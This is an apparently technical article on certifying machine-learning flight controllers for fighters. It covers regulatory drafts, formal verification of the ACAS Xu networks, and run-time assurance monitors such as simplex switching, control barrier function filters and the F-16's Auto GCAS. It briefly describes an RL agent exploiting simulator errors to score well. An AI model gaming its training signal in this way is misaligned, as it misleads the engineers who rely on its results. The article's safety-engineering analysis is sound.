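EASA is separately writing narrower, binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will add reinforcement learning later and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale that the current proposal does not permit a certified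 system to keep learning in operation. Developers would retrain it on the ground and introduce each update through a controlled change process.

The main industry standard has the same gap. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards for civil aviation, are jointly preparing it as ARP6983 / ED-324. According to a presentation on the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before deployment and excludes any component that needs an assurance level above C, the level for failures with major effects. It leaves reinforcement learning for a second issue.

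The standard is also late. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to finish a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, so the second issue is unlikely to appear soon.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" systems, whose behaviour is fixed before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which change in use. It proposes to start with learned systems. The roadmap sets out principles and future work, but does not give applicants a method of compliance for any type of training.

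In practice, the FAA works case by case. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes a panel at which Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said the company had spent more than a year working with the agency on its first certifiable machine learning component, which calculates the best cruise altitude. Ford said Collins deliberately chose a modest function to test the approval route rather than to add a new capability.

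| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, draft third issue | Consultation closed August 2026 | Included | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | To follow later | Not permitted |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft | Excluded | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | No specific method | Treated separately, after "learned" systems |

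The first issue of ARP6983 would therefore not cover a fighter agent trained by reinforcement learning. If the agent's failure could destroy the aircraft, it would also need a higher assurance level than that issue covers. These documents do not bind military programmes, since EASA does not regulate military aircraft. A military authority could accept the same process as a method of compliance now, but it would have to work out the requirements for reinforcement learning largely by itself.

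### Proving a property for every input

The tests described so far only sample a network's behaviour. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a chosen region. The toy altitude network from the discussion of DO-178C is small enough to verify by hand. It took x, the number of hundreds of feet below the target altitude, and calculated:

pitch = −5h<sub>1</sub> + 10h<sub>2</sub>, where h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x) and h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x − 1)

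Suppose the developers want to prove that the network never commands the nose down when the aircraft is between 200 and 1,000 feet too low (2 ≤ x ≤ 10). A fast method finds limits for each unit separately. Here h<sub>1</sub> is between 2 and 10 and h<sub>2</sub> is between 1 and 9, so the pitch command is between −50 + 10 = −40 and −10 + 90 = 80 degrees. This range includes nose-down commands, so it doesn't prove the property. The limits are too loose because they allow h<sub>1</sub> = 10 and h<sub>2</sub> = 1 together, which no single value of x can produce.

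A more exact method uses the fact that both units are on throughout the region. The formula then becomes −5x + 10(x − 1) = 5x − 10, which is never negative when x is at least 2. This proves the property for every value in the region, including untested ones. For a region starting at x = 0, a verification program would split the problem at x = 1, where the second unit turns on, and find the faulty nose-down commands. Programs for larger networks likewise calculate quick limits and split the region or the on-off cases wherever those limits are too loose.

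#### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known application in aviation is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the advice from a mathematical model of encounters and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

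Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are to continue as before or to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 13,305 weights and six layers of 50 units, and even these 300 units have far too many on-off combinations to check one by one.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property covered encounters with another aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft flying faster than 950 feet per second. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested would give "continue as before" the best score in these encounters. The proofs took about eight hours in total.

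This was impressive for the time, but the region is so small that at those speeds the two aircraft would meet in less than a second. The proof rules out one absurd piece of advice at the last moment, but it provides very little evidence about whether the system prevents collisions. Reluplex timed out on another property, which covered the whole input range of one network. For a third property, it found an input that testers could easily have missed, at which the network gave the wrong advice.

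Verification programs have improved much since then. Researchers have compared them since 2020 in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, which uses the ACAS Xu networks as one of its standard problems. The leading entrants now settle nearly every ACAS Xu question within about two minutes. The contest's problems have also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The program α,β-CROWN won every contest from 2021 to 2025.

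The number of weights is a poor guide to what can be proved about a network, though. Results for very large networks usually cover only slight changes to particular images, a tiny fraction of all possible images. The developers of a flight controller with just 72,196 weights would want proofs over wide ranges of speed, altitude and attitude, and wider ranges require much more splitting. Baheri, Ren and colleagues judged in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) that autonomous decision-making models in avionics generally have too many dimensions for formal methods. That now looks too pessimistic for narrow properties of small networks, but it is probably still right for a fighter agent across its whole operational design domain.

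Proving that a whole flight is safe is also harder than proving that a single command is. To show, for example, that an aircraft never descends below its minimum altitude, engineers have to combine the network with equations of motion and follow every possible state through many successive commands. The calculated range of states tends to widen at each step until it is too wide to be useful. Recent VNN-COMP problems include a learned controller for a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane. A fighter manoeuvring hard in three dimensions, close to a stall, is considerably harder to verify.

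### What carries over to a fighter

Military work on certifying learned software has lagged behind civil work, according to *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. The thesis applies EASA's objectives to a camera-based system that guides air-to-air refuelling and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement for military use.

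Refuelling suits the civil process well. Engineers can photograph the receiving aircraft in many kinds of light and weather, measure its true position and label the images. The receiving pilot also cooperates, unlike an opponent in a dogfight.

An average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk against such an opponent. Suppose an agent loses control in one of every 10,000 simulated engagements, always when the opponent cuts across its nose at low speed. The risk is small against opponents who fly that manoeuvre only by chance. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can repeat the manoeuvre in every fight. The failure rate in combat could then be thousands of times higher than in testing, even though the test measurement was correct, because the manoeuvre would occur far more often.

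Formal verification handles this problem better. A developer could try to prove that the agent always commands the nose up when the aircraft is descending steeply near its minimum altitude, wherever the opponent is. The opponent's position and speed are inputs like any others, and the proof covers every value in the stated range, whatever caused it. Jamming is a separate problem, because a network that responds correctly to its inputs may still fly the aircraft into the ground if an enemy makes the altitude sensor read 5,000 feet too high.

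#### Learning from a simulator's mistakes

Real data are also scarce. In the panel discussion Evans reports on, Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix said his team had flown more than 17,000 air-to-air encounters to train software that detects nearby aircraft. No air force could fly that many realistic dogfights near the limits of controlled flight, so most of the evidence for certifying a fighter agent has to come from simulation.

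An error in the simulator can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in ordinary testing. Suppose the simulator gives the aircraft slightly too much lift at a steep angle to the airflow. A human test pilot might rarely fly at that angle. But training favors whatever raises the agent's score, and tighter turns raise it, so the agent may well learn to fly at that angle for much of each fight, and its simulated results would still be excellent.

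Baheri and colleagues propose using several simulators of differing accuracy to find a controller's failures. A search program uses a fast, simple simulator to look for disturbances that make the controller fail. It then runs the most promising cases on a slower, more accurate simulator and uses the results to correct the simple one. In early results, this found more failures with fewer runs of the accurate simulator, but the test was a grid world, a very simple environment in which an agent moves between squares.

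Even the most accurate simulator needs checking against real flight. A cautious programme could restrict the operational design domain to speeds, altitudes and angles where flight tests have confirmed the simulator's predictions. The agent could then not use some of the manoeuvres that made it attractive, at least until flight tests had covered them too.

### Performance inside the safe limits

Despite these problems, direct assurance can show how well a learned controller performs within its limits, which run-time assurance can't do. A monitor that enforces altitude and g limits can't distinguish a skilled controller from one that flies in circles, because neither breaks a limit.

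Airworthiness doesn't cover combat tactics, but poor performance can be unsafe even when the aircraft stays inside the limits. For example, an uncrewed aircraft's learned controller might fly slightly crooked approaches, and each time the monitor would correctly order it to climb away and try again. No single command is dangerous and the monitor never fails, but after enough attempts the aircraft runs out of fuel.

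For a problem like this, a programme can realistically run enough tests. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 1,000 fails, it needs about 3,000 consecutive successes under representative conditions. It could fly most of them in a simulator if real landings had shown that the simulator was accurate near the runway. The test conditions can also resemble those in service much more closely than they would for a dogfight, because in peacetime no opponent is interfering with the landing. The same evidence would be far too weak to show that the controller almost never causes a crash.

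## Run-time assurance by switching and by filtering

In run-time assurance, a verified monitor overrides or corrects dangerous commands during flight, so engineers do not have to prove that a learned controller almost never causes a crash. The method does not depend on how the controller works, so the controller can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes two main approaches to run-time assurance. The simplex architecture switches command completely from the unverified controller to a verified backup controller. A safety filter leaves the unverified controller in command and changes each of its commands only as much as safety requires.

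### What other safeguards miss

Fighters already have several safeguards that look similar, one of which is redundancy. A fly-by-wire aircraft usually runs its control software on three or four computers and compares their outputs, so that one broken computer can't move the control surfaces by itself. This works well against random hardware failures. But if the computers all run the same frozen network and it produces a bad command, they will all output that command, and the comparison won't detect it.

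Fault detection checks for broken parts, such as a sensor whose reading has stuck, but a learned controller can fly an aircraft into a hill even when no part is broken.

A flight-envelope limiter comes closest, and Hobbs and colleagues count envelope protection as a use of run-time assurance. The g limiter in the earlier DO-178C example keeps one quantity below a fixed value. But a fighter in a steep, steady dive can stay within its g and speed limits until it hits the ground. To prevent that, the monitor must predict where the aircraft will be several seconds later and whether it will still have room to recover.

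Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where a failure would not matter much. Its extra components can fail, need their own certification evidence and give an intruder more to attack. Hobbs and colleagues also think some confidence in the underlying controller is still needed.

### The simplex architecture

Computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s to let engineers upgrade the control software of a running system without having to trust the new version.

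Sha later explained the principle with a sorting program, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting method is correct, but can't prove this for a fast one. The programmer can run the fast method first and pass its output through the slow one, which fixes any items left out of order and has almost nothing to do if there are none. As long as the fast method hasn't lost any items, the user always gets a correct list and usually gets it quickly.

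An aircraft is harder to protect than a list, because a correct recovery is useless if it starts too late. The architecture has four parts, which might run through the following cycle 50 times a second:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller calculates its own command, which would begin a recovery.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to, and checks whether the backup could still recover the aircraft from there.
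4. The switch sends the proposed command to the control surfaces if the check succeeds, and the backup's command if it fails.

Engineers normally verify every part of the system except the AI controller. This is realistic because the backup controller only has to fly one or two recovery manoeuvres reliably and doesn't have to win a dogfight.

#### The condition for safety

If the minimum altitude is zero, an aircraft in a steep dive 50 metres above the ground is still within its limits, but no controller can stop it from crashing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states in which the aircraft is within its limits now from the safe set, which contains only the states from which it can stay within them.

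For a given backup controller, a set of states S is safe if it has two properties:

- No state in S breaks a limit.
- From any state in S, the backup's next command leads to another state in S.

Suppose the aircraft starts in S and the monitor accepts a proposed command only if it leads to a state in S. Accepted commands then keep the aircraft in S, and when the monitor rejects a command, the aircraft stays in S because of the second property. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the aircraft never breaks a limit, whatever the unverified controller proposes. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof along these lines.

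For the proof to apply, engineers must ensure that the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's state is accurate enough, that its prediction matches how the aircraft really flies, and that the backup performs as calculated. An error in any of these can break the guarantee even though the logic is sound.

### How much height a recovery needs

Ground avoidance shows how the monitor's trigger depends on the aircraft's state. Suppose a fighter is diving at speed V and the backup controller pulls up at n g. About 1 g of this supports the aircraft's weight, which leaves n − 1 to bend its path upwards. The path is then roughly part of a circle with radius

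R = V²/(g(n − 1))

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 250 m/s, or about 490 knots, with a 5 g pull-up, the radius is about 1,590 m. An aircraft in a dive of angle θ loses R(1 − cos θ) before it is level, which comes to 213 m for a 30-degree dive.

The pull-up also takes time to begin, because sensors have to measure the state, computers have to process it, and the aircraft may have to roll upright. If this takes t seconds, the aircraft loses another Vt sin θ of altitude. At 30 degrees, one second of delay adds 125 m, for a total of 338 m. At 60 degrees, the total with the same delay is about 1,010 m, three times as much.

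| Speed | Dive angle | Height lost in one second of delay | Height lost in the 5 g pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 30° | 125 m | 213 m | 338 m |
| 250 m/s | 60° | 217 m | 796 m | 1,013 m |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 150 m | 307 m | 457 m |
| 300 m/s | 60° | 260 m | 1,147 m | 1,407 m |

The circle is an approximation. Gravity opposes the pull-up less when the nose points steeply down, so the real path curves slightly more tightly at first. Allowing for this at constant speed reduces the calculated height loss in the 250 m/s pull-ups by about 4 m at 30 degrees and 46 m at 60 degrees. Engineers add a buffer because other errors can reduce the clearance. The aircraft may speed up before it begins to pull, the terrain may rise ahead of it, and the altitude reading may be wrong.

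#### Why a fixed trigger height performs badly

A monitor with a single trigger height would have to set it for the worst dive. If dives of up to 60 degrees at 250 m/s are possible, that height is about 1,010 m. In a 30-degree dive, the monitor would then intervene about 670 m higher than necessary, more than five seconds before the last moment the backup could recover. An agent in a dogfight could lose its opponent in that time, and an opponent who noticed the rule could escape the agent by staying below 1,010 m.

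A stronger backup also makes the safe set larger, which leaves the learned controller more room. A pull-up at 8 g instead of 5 g would reduce the height needed in the 60-degree dive from about 1,010 m to 670 m, but it would put more load on the airframe and on any pilot. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to injure, so its designers could choose a more violent recovery if the structure allowed it.

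#### Predicting the wrong path

The monitor has to predict the path of the backup's recovery. Miller and colleagues show that the popular approach of predicting the unverified controller's path, and intervening only if it leads to a crash within the next few seconds, is unsafe. Suppose an agent is 700 m above the ground in the 60-degree dive at 250 m/s. If it carries on, it will still be about 50 m up after three seconds, so a monitor that predicts three seconds ahead would not intervene. But the backup needs about 1,010 m to recover, so it is already too late.

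This rule is correct but can be too cautious. In the same situation, an agent able to pull 8 g might recover by itself from 700 m. Because nobody has verified the agent, the monitor would still take command at 1,010 m, whether or not the agent was about to pull up.

Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this caution by training the switch with reinforcement learning, using large penalties for unsafe states. They simulated cars and aircraft following a leader, in some cases around obstacles. The usual look-ahead methods sometimes caused safety violations, while the trained switch caused none in the cases tested. The trained switch also often increased the use of the unverified controller by more than 50%, although in two of the five scenarios one of the usual methods used that controller more.

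The trained switches were neural networks with between about 530,000 and 2.1 million parameters. Miller and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under their penalties would be safe if a safe policy exists, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee finding one that is optimal. Using such a network as the monitor on a fighter would bring back the certification problem that engineers add a monitor to avoid.

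### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

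Auto GCAS is a simplex system in which the unverified controller is a human. It is the main precedent for putting a learned controller under a monitor, because air forces have used it on many aircraft for years. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flight tests on an F-16 began in 2009, the system entered service in late 2014, and more than 600 F-16s carried it when the company wrote the page.

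The system continually predicts the path it would fly to recover, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. It compares this path with a digital terrain map raised by a safety buffer. If the path touches the raised terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre and keeps command until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Engineers call this latching, and it prevents rapid switching at the edge of the safe set. The height at which the system intervenes varies widely, as the earlier calculation suggests. Popular Science reported two cases over the Nevada range in which the pilot had passed out and the system took over, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

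#### How many aircraft it has saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated and seem to be several years old, so the current total is probably higher. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved.

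The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin count F-22 saves differently. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Safety Center credits the software with saves in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 case definite. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the software. In both Nevada cases, the pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, and they might have woken in time without it.

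Despite this uncertainty, the record is strong evidence that a simple, automatic recovery can work on a fighter in ordinary service. It is weaker evidence about how often the system fails, because a list of saves doesn't include the times it should have intervened and didn't. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of the deaths caused by flying a working F-16 into the ground, but this figure is a claim about the system's capability rather than a count of deaths prevented.

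#### The rule against nuisance interventions

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among the safety system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The reason was practical, as one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably cause pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive at the ground in various ways and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an intervention doesn't count as a nuisance if it comes within 1.5 seconds of the last moment at which the recovery would clear the ground. In the 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, this allows the system to intervene between about 525 m and 338 m.

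In the system's first save, the software pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack at "the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The limit matters because pilots fly such attacks deliberately, and a more cautious monitor would have interrupted many successful ones. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives them less protection.

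An agent won't switch off its monitor in frustration, as a pilot might. Engineers could therefore accept earlier interventions than pilots would, although these would reduce combat performance. The trigger setting then depends on how much performance they are willing to give up for the added safety margin.

#### Where the system does not protect

Under the "do no harm" requirements, Auto GCAS doesn't intervene during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is at too large an angle to the airflow, because its recovery could make matters worse. It must also stay inactive if a system that supports it has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for instance, could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Its designers added hardware and software checks to catch single failures of this kind.

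The loss of a Taiwanese F-16V at sea on 6 January 2026 drew attention to the same dependence. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his altitude. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, because the older jets' analogue flight controls need new wiring and a special computer to use it. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the accident on the missing system. He told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and couldn't have acted if that computer had failed.

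Learned controllers might also need rescuing more often than human pilots. Suppose the recovery fails once in every 1,000 interventions. If a human pilot triggers it once in 100,000 flight hours, the recovery will fail to prevent a crash about once in 100 million hours. An agent that dives to the limit every ten hours would crash about once in 10,000 hours with the same monitor. The F-16's record comes from pilots who were trying to avoid the ground, so it can't simply be applied to an agent that treats the monitor's limit as part of its normal operating range.

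The laboratory says Auto GCAS moved to the F-35 in 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version continues. The U.S. Navy also plans to install the system on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

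### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

The standards body ASTM International has turned the simplex idea into a written practice for uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), replaced one from 2017. Its worked examples include a ground collision avoidance system and an autopilot based on machine learning.

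ASTM uses the term "complex function" for any component that hasn't gone through accepted aerospace design assurance. Examples include a neural network, a car part with a long service record, or a program whose source code is unavailable. Everything around it must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that its developers applied an acceptable level of rigour. The required level comes from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

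| ASTM's assured component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for consistency and passes on only data that the other components can trust |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects the source of the output |
| RTA switch | Sends the selected output to the rest of the aircraft |
| Recovery function | Produces commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state |

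ASTM adds a separate input manager, which Sha's architecture lacks. This addresses the problem Huang described, that even a perfect monitor can let the aircraft crash if it is given a wrong altitude. The input manager might compare the altimeter reading with the height from satellite navigation and the terrain map, then check that the two change consistently with the measured rate of descent.

Under the standard, engineers set "predefined bounds" that the aircraft must never cross, and any violation counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. From these bounds they calculate a trigger threshold for the monitor, which the aircraft reaches before the bound itself. In the ground-avoidance example, the bound is the ground and the threshold is 338 m for the 30-degree dive. Both limits may vary during flight, but engineers have to determine them during design.

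To set the threshold, engineers have to add up every delay. The 2017 edition listed the time to process the sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to act, and the time for the recovery to begin moving the aircraft. These might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, which add up to the one-second delay in the calculation. If a computer upgrade doubled the first two, the aircraft would lose another 25 m of altitude in the 30-degree dive. The 2021 edition includes an example of how to set timing requirements.

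Engineers also have to identify the protection's coverage, which ASTM defines as the conditions in which both a monitor and a suitable recovery exist. A monitor that detects an approaching stall adds no coverage if the only available recovery is a hard pull-up, which would make the stall worse. By this definition, Auto GCAS has no coverage during refuelling.

An applicant complies by deriving requirements for its own system from the standard, adding them to the aircraft's specification, and verifying and validating them. The standard doesn't supply the numbers, so the applicant must still work out how much height a recovery needs and show that the answer is right. The standard also doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software.

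Run-time assurance appeals to developers partly because they may be able to upgrade the complex function later with fewer changes to the approval. But the 2017 edition also noted that repeated recoveries in one mission could indicate that the complex function was performing badly, so even with good monitoring, the controller should not constantly depend on it.

#### When several limits conflict

Besides avoiding the ground, a fighter may have to avoid other aircraft and stay inside a test range. ASTM allows several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft, provided they don't compete to produce the same output. Ground avoidance and mid-air avoidance would normally both need to control pitch and roll, so engineers have to combine them.

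One option is a single system that accounts for every hazard together. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does this for the ground and other aircraft, and rejects any manoeuvre that would avoid one by hitting the other. Hobbs and colleagues say this gives better solutions but greatly increases cost and development time.

Another option is to keep a separate monitor and recovery for each hazard and rank the hazards. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture does this, and deals with the most urgent hazard first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify each part separately, but the aircraft may cross one limit while it avoids another. For example, an aircraft that is about to both hit a hill and leave the test range will pull up first, and may leave the range. This may well be the right choice, but someone has to decide on that priority before flight.

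### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

Switching takes all control away from the learned controller within a fraction of a second, even if a small change to its command would have been enough. A safety filter makes that small change instead.

The filter needs a number that measures how much safety margin remains. Engineers write this as h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, and choose it so that h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then finds the command u closest to the command the learned controller requested, u<sub>des</sub>, such that the margin doesn't shrink too quickly:

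choose u to minimise |u − u<sub>des</sub>|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that engineers choose. Under the rule, h can fall quickly when the margin is large but only slowly when it is small. If h falls as fast as allowed, it equals h(0)e<sup>−αt</sup> after t seconds, which approaches zero but never becomes negative, so the aircraft never leaves the safe set.

This only works if, in every state in the safe set, the aircraft can produce at least one command that satisfies the rule. A function h that meets this condition is called a control barrier function. The rule can be more general than multiplication by a constant. Hobbs and colleagues call the method active set invariance filtering. A set is invariant if a system that starts inside it always stays inside.

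#### A worked filter

Consider an aircraft descending at v = 40 m/s towards a minimum altitude, which engineers call the floor. Its height above the floor is z, and it can accelerate up or down at no more than 20 m/s². At full upward acceleration, it needs v²/(2 × 20) = 40 m to stop its descent. The safety margin is the height left over:

h = z − v²/40

Height falls at v, and an upward acceleration u reduces v at the rate u. The margin therefore changes at the rate dh/dt = −v(1 − u/20). If α is 0.5 per second, the rule becomes

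u ≥ 20(1 − 0.5h/v)

The right-hand side never exceeds 20 while h is zero or positive, so a permitted command always exists and h is a control barrier function for this descent. Each row of the next table is a separate case in which the aircraft is descending at 40 m/s and the agent requests zero acceleration, which would hold that descent rate.

| Height above the floor | Safety margin h | Least upward acceleration permitted | Filter's output | Simplex output |
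|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 160 m | −20 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 120 m | 80 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | 20 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 20 m/s² |

At 200 m the agent can do anything the aircraft is capable of. At 120 m it can hold its descent rate but not increase it, and at 80 m the filter begins to slow the descent. An ideal simplex monitor does nothing until 40 m and then applies full upward acceleration. A real one would need to act earlier to allow for its reaction time.

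α sets how gradually the filter intervenes. With α at 2 per second instead of 0.5, this agent could keep its descent rate unchanged down to 60 m, but the correction would then build up over a much shorter distance.

A badly chosen h can make the filter useless. If engineers used height alone (h = z), the rule would depend on the current descent rate, which no command can change instantly. The command u would not appear in the rule, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Including the stopping distance in h solves this, because acceleration immediately affects how fast the margin shrinks.

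The calculation must also allow for disturbances. If a downdraught could push the aircraft down at up to 3 m/s², only 17 m/s² of upward acceleration would be assured, and the stopping distance would rise from 40 m to 47 m. A robust control barrier function satisfies the rule for every disturbance within a stated range, so the guarantee depends on whether that range is realistic.

#### Which approach is better for a fighter

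Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a simple simulated vehicle moving towards a wall. Both methods kept the vehicle safe. The filters responded more smoothly, but they began to intervene earlier, so the vehicle could use slightly less of the available space. Filters also usually need more computing power, because the aircraft's computer has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

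In a dogfight, a filter can disrupt the agent's maneuver less than a simplex backup would. If the agent requests a hard descending turn, the filter could preserve most of the turn while reducing the descent. A simplex backup would roll the wings level and pull up, which ends the turn and gives the opponent an opportunity.

Switching is easier to verify, however. Engineers can test one recovery manoeuvre repeatedly, and a pilot can recognise it. A filter combines the agent's command with its own correction, so it can produce many manoeuvres that nobody designed or practised. Each command satisfies the rule, but engineers have to trust the mathematics and the aircraft model to conclude that the whole flight is safe.

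Finding h is also much harder for a real fighter than for the vertical descent. The safe set depends on speed, attitude, weight, fuel and the surrounding terrain, and usually has no simple formula. Engineers can instead define it through a backup controller, as Auto GCAS does, and calculate the controller's recovery path repeatedly during flight. The filter then adjusts the agent's commands so that this recovery stays available. A backup controller is useful in any case, because a gust or a modelling error can push the aircraft outside the safe set, where the optimisation may have no solution.

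Hobbs and colleagues describe simplex as a near-term path to certification and note that the second edition of the ASTM standard opened the way for filters. A programme can use both, as the X-62A's developers did by combining safety trips with a filter called Guardrails.

### Checking the backup during flight

Ordinary simplex requires engineers to prove before flight that the backup controller can recover from every state in the safe set. For an aircraft avoiding many others at once, this may be nearly as hard as verifying the learned controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking each recovery during flight instead.

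In this design, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the one the learned controller requested and continues with a recovery. A verified decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout and could then remain safe indefinitely. The module stores each accepted sequence and sends its first command to the aircraft. If it rejects a sequence, it continues with the last one it accepted.

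Suppose an agent is diving and the module has stored the sequence "continue for 0.1 seconds, roll level, pull up at 5 g, then circle". After 0.1 seconds the agent commands a further dive, and the backup proposes a new recovery from the lower position. The simulation shows that the aircraft would hit the ground during this recovery, so the module rejects it and carries out the rest of the stored sequence, which it has already checked and which is still safe. It does the same if the backup software crashes, returns no result or takes too long.

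Mehmood and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays safe if it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. They assume nothing about the learned controller or the backup, so the result holds even if both are neural networks and both are wrong. A poor backup doesn't make the system less safe, but it forces the module to reject more of the learned controller's commands.

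Black-box simplex was tested in simulation on groups of F-16s avoiding one another, controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. In one test, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. With the networks alone in control, two aircraft collided. With black-box simplex, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

Engineers still have to verify the decision module, and its simulation must match the real aircraft closely enough. The module must also finish in time, which is harder when wind and sensor errors force it to check a range of possible paths instead of one. Every sequence has to end in something that is safe indefinitely, and a fighter in flight can't stop the way a car can. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that aircraft could fly separate circles until a human takes over, but that is safe only while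 the fuel lasts.

### Neural networks under a monitor on real aircraft

Most of this evidence comes from human pilots or simulations. Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace have worked on a neural network supervised by a monitor on an aircraft, which is the combination that matters most here.

In their 2020 taxiing demonstration, a neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, and a conventional controller used the estimate to steer. The researchers surrounded the network with several monitors, in an architecture based on the 2017 ASTM standard. They reported that this architecture kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects.

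Run-time assurance is easier for taxiing because the aircraft can stop. In 2022 the team published a flight test of a neural network for avoiding other aircraft, again with run-time assurance. This was harder because an aircraft can't stop in flight, so if the network fails to turn away from an approaching aircraft, the backup must avoid the collision itself. Miller and colleagues cite both projects as examples of experimental technology that engineers have been able to try out because of run-time assurance.

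These projects suggest that the architecture can work outside a simulator. They provide much less evidence of its reliability, and neither involved a fighter manoeuvring near its limits. By the earlier formula for failure-free flight hours, even 100 hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below three per 100 hours.

Ordinary flight hours are an inefficient way to test a monitor, however, because it rarely intervenes. A test pilot can deliberately trigger one recovery after another in a single flight, above an imaginary floor set well clear of the real ground. The 3,000 consecutive successes suggested earlier for landing approaches would therefore be a realistic target for recoveries too. A human pilot or a simple test program could set up the dives for much of that testing, since a recovery from a given state doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural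 network flew the aircraft into it.

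## What the X-62A flights did and showed

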